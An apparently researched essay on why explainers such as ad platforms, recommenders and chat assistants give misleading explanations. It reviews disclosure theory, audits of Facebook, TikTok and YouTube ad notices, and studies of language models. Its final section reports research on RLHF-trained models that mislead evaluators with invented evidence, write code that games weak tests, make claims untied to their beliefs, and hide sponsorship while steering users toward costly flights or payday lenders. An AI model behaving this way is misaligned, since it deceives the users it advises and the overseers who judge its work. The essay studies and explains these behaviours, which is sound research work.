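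Modest steering may barely reduce customers' satisfaction. Abdollahpouri and colleagues cite two studies with real people, one of them a field test in which a company emailed recommendations to customers. In both, recommendations that took profit into account raised average revenue without significantly reducing satisfaction. The researchers could have missed a small reduction, but the company could miss it too.

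Reputation works best for explainers that people use often and can judge afterwards. A viewer picks dozens of films a year and knows which ones bored her. Someone refused a loan may deal with that lender only once and can't tell a candid letter from an evasive one, so she has nothing to report to other applicants.

### Do sceptical recipients force disclosure?

Another objection is that people can draw conclusions from what an explainer leaves out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that when a salesman knows more about his product than his customers do, they expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman analysed disclosure about product quality in the same year. In both models the seller can't lie but can withhold information.

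Suppose a service's films are worth one to five stars, with equal numbers of each, and beside each film it can show the true rating or nothing. If viewers assume that an unrated film is average, worth three stars, the service gains by showing the ratings of its four-star and five-star films. Viewers then realise that the unrated films are worth one, two or three stars, and average two. The service now gains by showing the threes as well. That lowers the average of the unrated films to 1.5, so it also gains by showing the twos. Only the one-star films are left unrated, and viewers can infer that they are worth one star. Because viewers are sceptical of missing ratings, the service ends up revealing the quality of every film, even though no law requires it.

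Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a simple game in which a sender holds private information and can reveal it to a receiver or stay silent. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to conclude from silence, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the film example, if viewers kept assuming that every unrated film was worth three stars, the service could hide all its one-star and two-star films, and viewers would overrate them by 1.5 stars on average. A column on the policy site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence implies.

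Explanations of algorithms are a harder case than this game because omissions are less noticeable. When most films have ratings beside them, viewers can see that one is missing. But every refusal letter leaves out nearly everything about the model, so an applicant can't treat each omission as bad news. If a letter mentions only her credit card balance, she has no particular reason to suspect that her address mattered.

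Full scepticism also has a limit, because it can extract only what the explainer knows, and the explainer decides beforehand how much to find out. For example, a shop that never estimates how likely its customers are to regret a purchase has nothing to disclose on the subject. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this limit with a version of their model in which the explainer sees the result privately and may conceal some or all of it, but the recipient can verify whatever the explainer reveals. The possible outcomes are the same as before.

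### When interests coincide

Many explainers want roughly what their recipients want. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point to studies in which recommendations matched to people's preferences increased sales or clicks, and to others in which irrelevant recommendations reduced trust. Most of the value Netflix gets from its recommender appears to come from finding viewers who were already inclined to like a film. A bank wants good borrowers to qualify. If this is the normal situation, the second premise gives little reason for concern, because an explainer rewarded for what people do is also rewarded for helping them.

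This is the best of the objections, and it is probably right for many everyday recommendations. But a good recommender doesn't necessarily give the shop a reason to explain well, because the better the recommendations are overall, the less the shop gains from helping the user spot the bad ones. Suppose that 60 of every 100 items suit her, rather than 30. Without labels, she sees a 60% chance of a good match and clicks on all 100 items, for a net gain of 60 − 40 = 20 points. Honest labels would raise her gain to 60 points but cut the shop's clicks from 100 to 60. The shop therefore does best by telling her nothing useful, for example by putting a warm but empty phrase beside each item.

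Kamenica and Gentzkow also found, in contrast to earlier work on strategic communication, that the explainer may give less information when the two sides' preferences are closer. So it isn't safe to assume that an explainer who broadly shares the audience's interests will give good explanations.

The objection helps show where explanations are most likely to go wrong. A travel site and its customer both want the customer to find a hotel she likes, and they disagree only about how much a higher commission should count. Reasons such as a convenient location are therefore likely to be sound, but the site would prefer not to mention its commission.

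### Trade secrets and gaming

An explainer may also leave things out for legitimate reasons. One practitioner whom Chen and colleagues interviewed feared that if the platform disclosed everything about its system, "our competitors will know it and design ways to beat us". Another pointed out that every recommendation involves several stages of matching and ranking, and that describing them all would spoil the experience. Lenders also have to worry that applicants will game a model by changing what it measures without changing what it is meant to predict.

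These are good reasons to keep a formula secret, but they justify fewer omissions than companies might like. A hotel site could say that commissions affect its rankings without revealing how it calculates them. The risk of gaming is a reason to hide factors that people can easily fake, but a weak reason to hide those they can change only by improving. A driver who takes a defensive driving course to lower her premium may really become less likely to crash, which benefits the insurer too. The users Chen and colleagues interviewed mostly didn't want to know the algorithm anyway. Several cared more about which of their personal data the system used. One wanted an explanation when a recommendation was bad, to learn whether the system was incompetent or "just deliberate to make some mistakes for some profits".

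Partial explanations carry a risk of their own, which Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback*, examined mathematically. They first show that an explanation tailored to each person serves the decision-maker at least as well as a single explanation for everybody, because it gives finer control over how people respond. They then ask when a partial explanation leads someone to act against her own interests. Suppose an insurer's explanation suggests that a $150 driving course would cut a customer's premium by $200, when it would really cut it by $100. She takes the course and loses $50. To rule out such losses whatever the customer's costs, the explanation must at least not exaggerate what she would gain from any change that lowers her premium:

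gain according to the explanation ≤ gain according to the model

In a simulation, 100 artificial customers each received a simplified formula that approximated the insurer's model near their own case. Each made the change that looked best according to the formula, and 49% ended up worse off than if they had done nothing. The model was an artificial curve with a single input, so little can be concluded about real insurers from the percentage, but the customers were misled without anyone intending it.

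Vo and colleagues recommend a different kind of partial explanation, which names one change and states the result, such as "take the course and your premium will be $900". The customer can compare the saving with the cost and decline if it isn't worth it. Such advice can't leave her worse off, even if the insurer picks the change at random, and it reveals very little of the model. But the insurer must state the new premium truthfully and honour it.

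That makes it a good answer to the claim that secrecy and honest advice are incompatible, but the standard it meets is low. The standard requires only that she end up no worse off than if she had done nothing, so she may still miss a much better option. A lender that recommends paying off a card, and sells the applicant a loan to do it, meets the standard even if waiting would have suited the applicant better. So does the shop that gets 60 clicks by labelling 30 unsuitable items, since its user ends up exactly as well off as she would have been without labels.

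## What audits of platforms' explanations have found

People outside a platform can test its explanations by setting up the cause of a decision themselves and comparing it with the reason the platform gives, even though they can't run most of the tests that need access to its model. Some researchers buy advertisements, choose who should see them, and compare those choices with the explanations the platform shows to people who see the ads. Others open test accounts, control everything the accounts do, and compare that activity with the platform's reasons for its recommendations.

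Neither method fully shows how the platform decided. An ad buyer knows which people she asked to reach, but not how the platform chose among those who fitted her criteria. Someone running a test account knows what the account did, so she can prove a reason false if it cites something the account never did. But she can't prove that a plausible reason played any part, because she doesn't know which of the account's actions the platform used.

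### Facebook ads with known targeting

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, audited the "Why am I seeing this?" button on Facebook's ads. They wrote a browser extension that recorded ads and their explanations, and recruited 35 users through their co-workers and families. The extension collected 26,173 ads.

The researchers then bought ads suggesting a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice and tried to reach the same 35 people. To make sure Facebook delivered the ads, they typically bid €25 per thousand views, although Facebook suggested €7 to €8. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one of the 35 people, which gave the researchers 254 explanations to compare with their own choices.

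Advertisers on Facebook in the United States could choose from more than 1,100 ready-made attributes, 45% of which came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted only people who had two or three chosen attributes. Everyone who saw these ads had all the required attributes, but Facebook's explanations never named more than one.

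Facebook seemed to follow fixed rules in choosing which attribute to name. When the attributes were of different types, it named a demographic one first, then an interest, then the advertiser's own customer list, and a behaviour only if there was nothing else. When they were of the same type, it named the one that most users had, in all 52 explanations used to test this. For example, an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) came with an explanation that mentioned only video games. Facebook also never mentioned that an advertiser had excluded a group. If an attribute came from a data broker, Facebook named the broker but not the attribute, which might have been the user's income.

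Naming the commonest attribute tends to hide the most informative one. Suppose a debt consolidation firm targets people who are interested in both video games and bankruptcy, on a platform with 2 billion users:

| Attribute | Users who have it | Share of users it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in video games | 900 million | 55% |
| Interest in bankruptcy | 1 million | 99.95% |

If the platform tells a user that a debt firm wants people interested in video games, the statement is true and even passes a deletion test, because she would not have seen the ad without that interest. But she learns almost nothing about why the firm picked her. Andreou and colleagues point out that a dishonest advertiser could exploit the rule by adding an attribute that nearly everyone has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which applied to 2 billion people.

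Facebook also suggested reasons that the advertiser had not chosen. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, yet every explanation added that the advertiser might want to reach people in or near a particular place, which was always where the user was at the time. Because Facebook introduced these details with "There may be other reasons", the researchers classed the explanations as misleading rather than incorrect. They did not believe Facebook was misleading people intentionally.

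The audit showed that Facebook's explanations were not always complete, since a single counterexample is enough to show this and the pattern held in every campaign that tested it. With only 35 users, the audit was too small to measure how often the explanations failed across the whole platform. A better defence of Facebook is that it never promised completeness. An article in The Conversation about the tests noted that Facebook's messages used phrases such as "one reason you're seeing this ad is". The messages also covered only the advertiser's choices, leaving out rival bids and Facebook's own predictions, which also affect whether someone sees an ad.

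Facebook later changed the tool. In *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads*, Thulasi (2019), a Facebook product manager, wrote that it had highlighted "one or two of the most relevant reasons" and would now show more, including the interests that matched a user with an ad. Thulasi attributed the change to feedback that the tools were hard to understand and navigate. Calling the old reasons the "most relevant" is hard to reconcile with the audit, in which Facebook picked the most common attribute of each type.

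### A TikTok account that never commented

In December 2022, TikTok (2022) announced a "Why this video" button for its main feed. The possible reasons for showing a video included what users watch, like, share, comment on or search for, which accounts they follow, and what is recent or popular in their region.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested TikTok's explanations with automated accounts in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. Some accounts only viewed videos, while others liked them, shared them or followed their creators, according to a summary by Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. The researchers then compared the reasons TikTok gave with each account's record and with data about the videos.

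Many of TikTok's explanations did not fit what the accounts had done. One account never commented on anything, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. This reason was false, whereas Facebook had mostly given true reasons but left some out.

TikTok's explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". These may well be factual, but a reason that appears in every explanation can't help a user understand why TikTok chose one popular video over thousands of others.

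The false reason could have an innocent cause. TikTok's announcement groups watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching together as "user interactions". If TikTok's software recorded only that an account had interacted with similar videos, and then gave one of these actions as the reason, it would make this kind of mistake. Even if this guess is right, the explanation is still inaccurate.

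Audits that use test accounts also have weaknesses. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier studies of which videos TikTok recommends, and found that the results had changed greatly in three years. The records they obtained from TikTok about their accounts suggested that its recommender had sometimes ignored the accounts' likes and follows. This is a serious problem for a study that assumes a like must have influenced the feed, but it doesn't affect the finding about comments, which depends only on the account never having commented.

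The 34% figure may not describe TikTok today. It may not describe the mobile app either, because earlier audits mainly studied the web version, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which presents a method for auditing the app.

### Four platforms under one law

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 26 requires platforms to give each person who sees an ad "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see it. The information must be clear, concise, unambiguous and directly accessible from the ad. According to the law's introductory text, it should also include the main profiling criteria and how people can change those criteria.

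In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) examined how four platforms explained ads to users. They used 48,511 explanations from people in Germany who had installed a browser extension. Most came from Facebook and went back to 2017, but they compared the platforms using 3,500 explanations from each, all from September 2024 to March 2025.

| | Explanations with specific details | Who chose the criteria, according to the explanations | Explanations that name a source of data |
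|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% | Advertiser's choices and platform's inferences listed separately | 72% |
| Facebook | 98.6% | Advertiser's choices and platform's inferences listed separately | 84% |
| X | 76.8% | The advertiser in 88.6%, the platform's algorithm in none | About 15% |
| YouTube | 1.1% | Nobody in 84% | About 15% |

Facebook's figure for data sources covers only the roughly half of its explanations where the researchers could work out the source.

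X might explain an ad by telling a user that the advertiser wants to reach people over 21 in Germany, while YouTube might tell her only "Your age". Both platforms must meet the same legal standard, but only X's explanation would let her notice that the platform had her age wrong.

The researchers sorted the explanations by searching for characteristic phrases, so the table measures how specific the wording was, not whether it was true. An explanation that gives an age range and a city counts as specific even if the platform chose the user for some other reason. Instagram's 99.6% is therefore good evidence of clarity but little evidence of faithfulness.

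### What YouTube left out

To test the explanations' accuracy, Benzaamia and colleagues created four YouTube profiles. One was not signed in, one had personalised ads off, one had personalised ads on but search history off, and one had both on. They used the profiles to search for things that attract advertisers, such as car rental and online banking. Across 60 searches, 11 ads appeared on all four profiles.

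For the profile with both settings on, YouTube consistently named search terms as a reason for these ads. For the other three, it cited only the time of day and general location. The researchers concluded that YouTube had used the searches in every case but told only some users.

The researchers found only eleven such ads, and because other companies had bought them, they had to infer how the ads were targeted. The inference is reasonable because the profiles were new, had no viewing history, and saw the same ads after the same searches, though an advertiser could in principle have reached some of them by location alone. If the inference is right, YouTube didn't tell the people most likely to care that their searches had played a role. Someone who turns off personalised ads and reads that an ad depended on the time and her location will probably think that her searches no longer affect the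 ads she sees.

### Explanations compared with public records

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to keep a public repository of their ads, with the main parameters used to target them. Auditors can therefore also compare what a platform tells a user about an ad with what it tells the public about the same ad.

Google's repository lacked 46.5% of the attributes that Google showed to YouTube users, and X's lacked 28.9% of those shown to its users. These omissions vary greatly in importance. The researchers could match only 189 YouTube ads to the repository. The explanations of those ads contained 441 attributes, and 205 were missing from the repository, including 131 instances of the time of day, for which it has no field. Excluding time of day, 74 of 310 attributes (24%) were missing.

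X's omissions followed a more worrying pattern. The figures that Benzaamia and colleagues report for 1,458 matched ads can be grouped by how personal the attributes are:

| Attributes that X showed to users | Number shown | Missing from the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Age and other demographics, location, and keywords in nearby posts | 2,500 | 4 (0.2%) |
| Interests, customer lists, past contact with the advertiser, and similarity to other audiences | 1,213 | 1,070 (88%) |

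The repository thus kept almost all of the innocuous attributes but omitted most of those based on tracking or inference. Some of the omissions may reflect measurement error, because X publishes its attributes as an unlabelled list of words and the researchers had to guess what some of them meant. They guessed, for example, that the name of an account meant people who resemble its followers. Even so, an auditor who relied on the list would struggle to find out how advertisers had used personal data.

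The repository of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives only age, gender and location. These matched what users saw, except in how precisely locations were described, but the repository omitted every interest and customer list. Counted the same way as for the other two companies, 453 of 1,598 attributes (28%) were missing.

Because a mismatch doesn't show which of the two accounts is wrong, the researchers tested Google's repository by buying a YouTube campaign in France. They chose no targeting except the country, which was compulsory, and let Google's software find the audience. The repository then listed location, demographic information and "contextual signals", and attributed all three to the advertiser. This was only one campaign, but the researchers' own settings show that the entry was wrong about the last two. Either Google's software had added them or nobody had used them.

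### When software chooses the audience

Automated targeting changes what a platform has to explain. When Andreou and colleagues bought their ads, they chose targeting attributes from a list, so Facebook could explain an ad by repeating some of those attributes. Advertisers can now leave the choice to the platform. Meta's Advantage+ audience uses people's past purchases, their browsing, and the reactions of similar users to predict who will respond.

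Suppose a dentist in a small town asks Meta to find new patients and limits the audience only to adults in the United States. Meta's model learns that people near the town respond to the ad and shows it to them. An explanation that the dentist wants to reach American adults would correctly describe the dentist's request, but it would omit the model's selection, which was the only step that narrowed the audience further.

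Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 Facebook ads from 201 people. For 67% of the ads for local services or events, the explanation gave only generic details such as age, gender, language and "United States". The researchers consider automation through Advantage+ a likely cause, but they could not prove this because Meta does not disclose which ads use it.

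The researchers also tested whether people could act on the explanations. They asked a random half of the participants to tell Facebook to show them fewer ads about parenting or weight control. The requests did not significantly reduce such ads, though each person supplied at most 22 ads, so the study could have missed a modest reduction. Most of the explanations for the related ads that still appeared were generic, and did not indicate why the ads kept coming or which setting might stop them.

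In February 2023 Meta began adding information about how its machine learning selects ads. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who worked on the update at Meta, write in *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* (2023) that the inputs to its ad models are extremely complex and that the models make "nonintuitive connections" between what people do and the ads they see. Users now get a list of the advertiser's choices and a separate list of their own activity, with lines such as "You have interacted with ads about travel". Benzaamia and colleagues, who traced Facebook's explanations from 2017 to 2025, found that the change made it clearer who had decided what. But broad topics replaced some of the exact details, and Facebook said less about where its data came from.

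The new lines are also harder to audit. A researcher who buys an ad and lets the platform choose the audience doesn't know why the platform showed it to a particular person, so she has no known reason to compare with the explanation. She can still detect when the platform attributes to her choices she didn't make, as in the French campaign, but she can't tell whether a stated reason such as "ads about travel" influenced the model.

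The code that platforms have published so far has been too incomplete to show whether their explanations are faithful. X has released the code of its feed recommender, but Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced it backwards from the feed and found 13 points where it relied on models, lists or settings that X had not released. Official audits under the Digital Services Act have not settled the question either. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of the audit reports, found that those for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical and overlooked how users experience the controls over recommendations.

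### Whom the errors favour

None of these researchers could see a company's internal discussions, so their audits show what was wrong with the explanations but not why. A fixed template costs less than an account of each decision. A model may be too complicated to summarise in a line. A cautious company may also prefer not to display a sensitive interest on a screen that someone else could see. Mistakes caused by cost or complexity alone should fall in every direction, so it helps to ask who benefits from the ones that researchers found:

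| Error | Who benefits | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook named the commonest attribute | Facebook and the advertiser, because the ad seems less intrusive | Caution about sensitive details |
| Facebook suggested a location the advertiser hadn't chosen | Nobody, as far as one can tell | Software that fills in a template |
| TikTok cited comments that the account never made | Hardly anyone, because users can spot the error | Software that treats all interactions alike |
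| YouTube omitted searches for users who had limited the use of their data | Google, because those users may think their searches no longer count | Software that reads only the saved profile |
| Google credited the advertiser with criteria it hadn't chosen | Google, because responsibility moves to the advertiser | A repository with one field for all criteria |

Three of the five errors favour the platform, and none clearly harms it. This fits the argument that explainers drift towards explanations that benefit them, but five errors are too few to establish a pattern, especially since researchers were looking for faults that would matter. TikTok's error also suggests carelessness, because a company that wanted to deceive people would probably not choose a claim that anyone who never comments can see is false.

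Errors can also come to favour a company without anyone planning it, if the company corrects the embarrassing ones faster. Suppose a platform's explanations start with 100 faults, 50 that make the platform look better and 50 that make it look worse. Over a year, complaints from users and lawyers lead its engineers to fix 40 of the unflattering faults but only 10 of the flattering ones. Of the 50 faults that remain, 40 flatter the platform.

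Model complexity is a weak excuse for some of the vagueness in platforms' explanations. When an advertiser asks to reach customers aged 25 to 40, the platform can repeat those numbers without understanding how its model works. Instagram and X show the age range, while YouTube shows only "Your age". This difference must come largely from what each company chose to show, whether to save effort, protect its advertisers or avoid awkward questions.

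Most of these audits concern notices that users see only if they click a button beside an ad. A company is unlikely to sell anything with such a notice, so its main incentive is to avoid complaints, like a lender writing a refusal letter. The praise that a shop shows beside a product is meant to increase sales, so its errors could be more common or more one-sided than those in the notices.

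## Language models as explainers trained on approval or paid by advertisers

A chat assistant can recommend a product and explain why in the same reply, so anything that influences the recommendation can influence the explanation too. The company that runs the assistant may earn money from what users buy. Even without such payments, developers train language models to write replies that people rate highly, and people may rate a convincing reason highly even if it played no part in the recommendation.

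### How approval becomes a reward

Developers train language models on human approval with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. People judge a sample of the model's replies. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, because asking people about every reply would cost too much. The developer then adjusts the language model until its replies get higher predicted scores. The paper distinguishes between a reply's correctness, a hurried evaluator's approval of it, and the approval the reward model predicts. The training directly raises only the predicted approval.

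Suppose a model advises a lender to refuse an applicant because of her postcode, and then writes two explanations. One names the postcode and the other names her debts. Raters can't see which fact produced the advice, but debts are a more sensible reason, so 70% of them prefer the explanation that names the debts. A standard reward model turns this into a score gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the model's original behaviour. The highest-scoring behaviour under that penalty is

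new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β) = old odds × (70/30)^(1/β)

If the two explanations were equally likely at first and β is 0.2, the odds become (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1 in favour of the debts. The model now gives the faithful explanation less than 2% of the time, although 30% of raters preferred it and none wanted to reward a false one. If the raters had been able to test the model, and 70% of them had then preferred the postcode, the odds would have been about 69 to 1 in favour of the faithful explanation.

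Raters can also favour pleasing replies for other reasons. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

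### Making wrong answers look right

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, tested whether language models can defend a wrong answer when someone tells them to. They took 500 common-sense questions with several possible answers, picked the second-best answer to each, and instructed the models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. People rated how convincing the answer was, from 1 to 5, without the explanation and then with it:

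| Model that wrote the explanation | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The ratings without explanations were for the same answers, so they should have been similar in all three rows, but they differ by up to 0.78 points, more than any of the explanations raised them. Some of the answers were also barely wrong. For example, ChatGPT had to argue that the government sometimes has too much "trouble", when the official answer was "control".

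The models' methods are more informative than the ratings. Another language model classified over 60% of the explanations for these questions as selecting facts or evidence to suit the answer. Later experiments give stronger evidence of the effect on readers. In one by Danry and colleagues, deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than wrong labels alone did.

Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can have a similar effect without any instruction to mislead. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew the programming language. They earned more for correct judgements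 and didn't know whether a reply came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences between chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments like these | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

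Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The reading model got better at defending wrong answers by inventing evidence, picking out passages that seemed to support them and arguing consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators tried, but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout let evaluators find the mistake. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

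The evaluators had strict time limits and would probably have caught some of the errors with more time. But they could compare an argument with the passage. Someone who asks a model why it gave an answer has nothing to compare the explanation with, so approval should be an even poorer guide to faithfulness than it was to correctness here.

### Claims that stop following what the model knows

After RLHF, a model might make false claims because the training has made its internal estimate of the facts less accurate, or because its claims no longer depend on that estimate. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two. They borrow "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth.

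In their experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B said that the product had the feature:

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
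| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and recorded the probability *p* that it gave to a statement being true. They compared *p* with the model's claim to the customer, *y*, which is 1 if it called the statement true and 0 if it called it false:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between *p* and *y*|

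Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 that four products have the feature. If it tells the customer yes, yes, no and no, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also says yes for the third product, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on what it believed to be true.

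RLHF raised the index by 0.285, which suggests that the model still had much of the information but had stopped reporting it. The probabilities only roughly measure what a model believes, but the table supports the same conclusion, because the researchers had given the assistant the facts.

One kind of selective explanation was also associated with more harm after the training. *Machine Bullshit* uses the word "paltering" for true statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while omitting its high risks. The researchers scored each customer's result from −1, for buying an unsuitable product, to 1, for buying the cheapest suitable one. Paltering was associated with a result 0.49 points worse before RLHF and 0.89 points worse afterwards. For unsupported claims, the difference stayed roughly the same, at 0.58 points before and 0.53 after. These are associations, so some other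 feature of the misleading replies may explain part of the harm.

The "human feedback" in this training came from a larger language model playing the customer. The effects were also much smaller outside the shop. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering and the other kinds of misleading language rose by about 8% to 10%.

Newer models can also learn to mislead if their reward depends only on persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and rewarded them only for changing the other party's beliefs. Against a stubborn opponent, the larger model's average effect on beliefs rose from 0.37 to 0.86. The models went from fabricating about one claim per game to more than six. They also fabricated more when discussing houses and nutrition, which were not part of this training. This reward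 resembles a sales commission more than ordinary RLHF, where a rater can at least mark down a claim she recognises as false.

By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which measured changes in people's attitudes, found no extra effect from training on preferences. Training a model to imitate examples of persuasive text increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, a small effect, and a further stage of preference training changed it by −0.01. Whether preference training makes a model more persuasive probably depends on what the raters preferred and on what the model could already do.

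### Does a trained model have incentives?

An incentive normally influences someone who wants the reward, and it isn't obvious that a language model wants anything. On one reading, a model's "incentive" is shorthand for selection, because training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common and low-scoring kinds rarer. The finished model receives no reward when it talks to a customer, but it still writes the kind of reply that scored well. Similarly, a streaming service's A/B tests can favor a line about an Academy Award because it gets clicks, even though a line of text can't want anything.

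On the other reading, the model has come to pursue an aim, such as approval, and chooses its words to achieve it. *Machine Bullshit* leans towards this reading. It proposes treating a model as an agent with an "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritises, and an "effective belief", meaning how it represents reality. It contrasts this with the view of Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who attribute the intent to the designers because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. It also cites Hicks and colleagues, who distinguish "hard" bullshit, where the speaker conceals their motives, from "soft" bullshit, where the speaker is indifferent to truth but has no hidden agenda.

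The shopping assistant may have said yes to please the customer, or training may simply have made yes a more common answer, and the experiments fit both readings. Wen and colleagues tested their own misleading model with a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and the detector did little better than chance. It almost perfectly recognised a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code. This difference is weak evidence that the two models work differently inside, since a detector can fail for many reasons.

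A better test would use a situation where the old kind of reply no longer earned approval. If a customer said she distrusted enthusiastic assistants, a model with a fixed habit would keep praising the product, while a model that pursued approval would tone the praise down. Even that result would be ambiguous if the training had included customers like her.

The argument about explainers' incentives needs only a process that selects for rewarded behaviour. Its second premise, that the reward depends on what recipients do, holds for a model trained on approval whether or not the model wants approval. Whether it wants approval matters more for predicting new behaviour, because a model with that aim could find ways to mislead that nobody had rewarded in training.

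### What chat assistants sell and promise

The businesses that run assistants have financial incentives. ChatGPT first showed advertisements in February 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT ads, which were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google had already put ads in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, in May 2025.

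OpenAI promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. The ads appear in a labelled section separate from the reply, and Plus and Pro subscribers don't see them. But the system that chooses the ads uses the conversation. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs auctions among advertisers.

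OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, announced in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Because she clicked an ad, she should know whose interests the agent serves, but it will present reasons to buy in the same conversational form as ordinary advice.

Outsiders could partly check the promise by asking the same shopping questions from free and paid accounts and comparing the answers, although the two kinds of account may also use different models. The comparison would miss any influence that affected both.

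### What assistants recommend when they know about sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens without this separation, when the operator tells the assistant itself about sponsors. They gave 23 language models the job of booking flights for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but left the choice to them. Each user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

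Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. A model that does this is partly following its operator's wishes, so the result reflects the operator's incentives as much as the model, but users get the same advice whichever is responsible.

A model that pursued the company's profit should have promoted the expensive flight more strongly as the commission rose from 1% to 20%. Wu and colleagues found that most models responded more consistently to the flight's cost relative to the user's wealth than to the commission. This is consistent with the models following a general instruction to favour sponsors, without any aim of their own to make money for the company. However, some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher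 commission could hardly increase the rate.

In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, but many models brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases and left out the price in 21%. They had assigned sponsorship at random, so a neutral assistant should have described the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in almost none. But Claude almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned the sponsored flight.

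*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. The replication also showed that such measurements are fragile. When the language model that judged the replies could also read the assistants' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, it rated the assistants as concealing sponsorship only 3% of the time, compared with the original figure of about 96%.

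The most alarming result concerned users in financial distress. When Maier and colleagues told the assistants to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at high cost, both OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials. The researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so they would also have counted warnings against such loans. They checked 30 replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%. That sample is too small to support such a precise figure, but the rate would still be very high even if a tenth of the replies were warnings.

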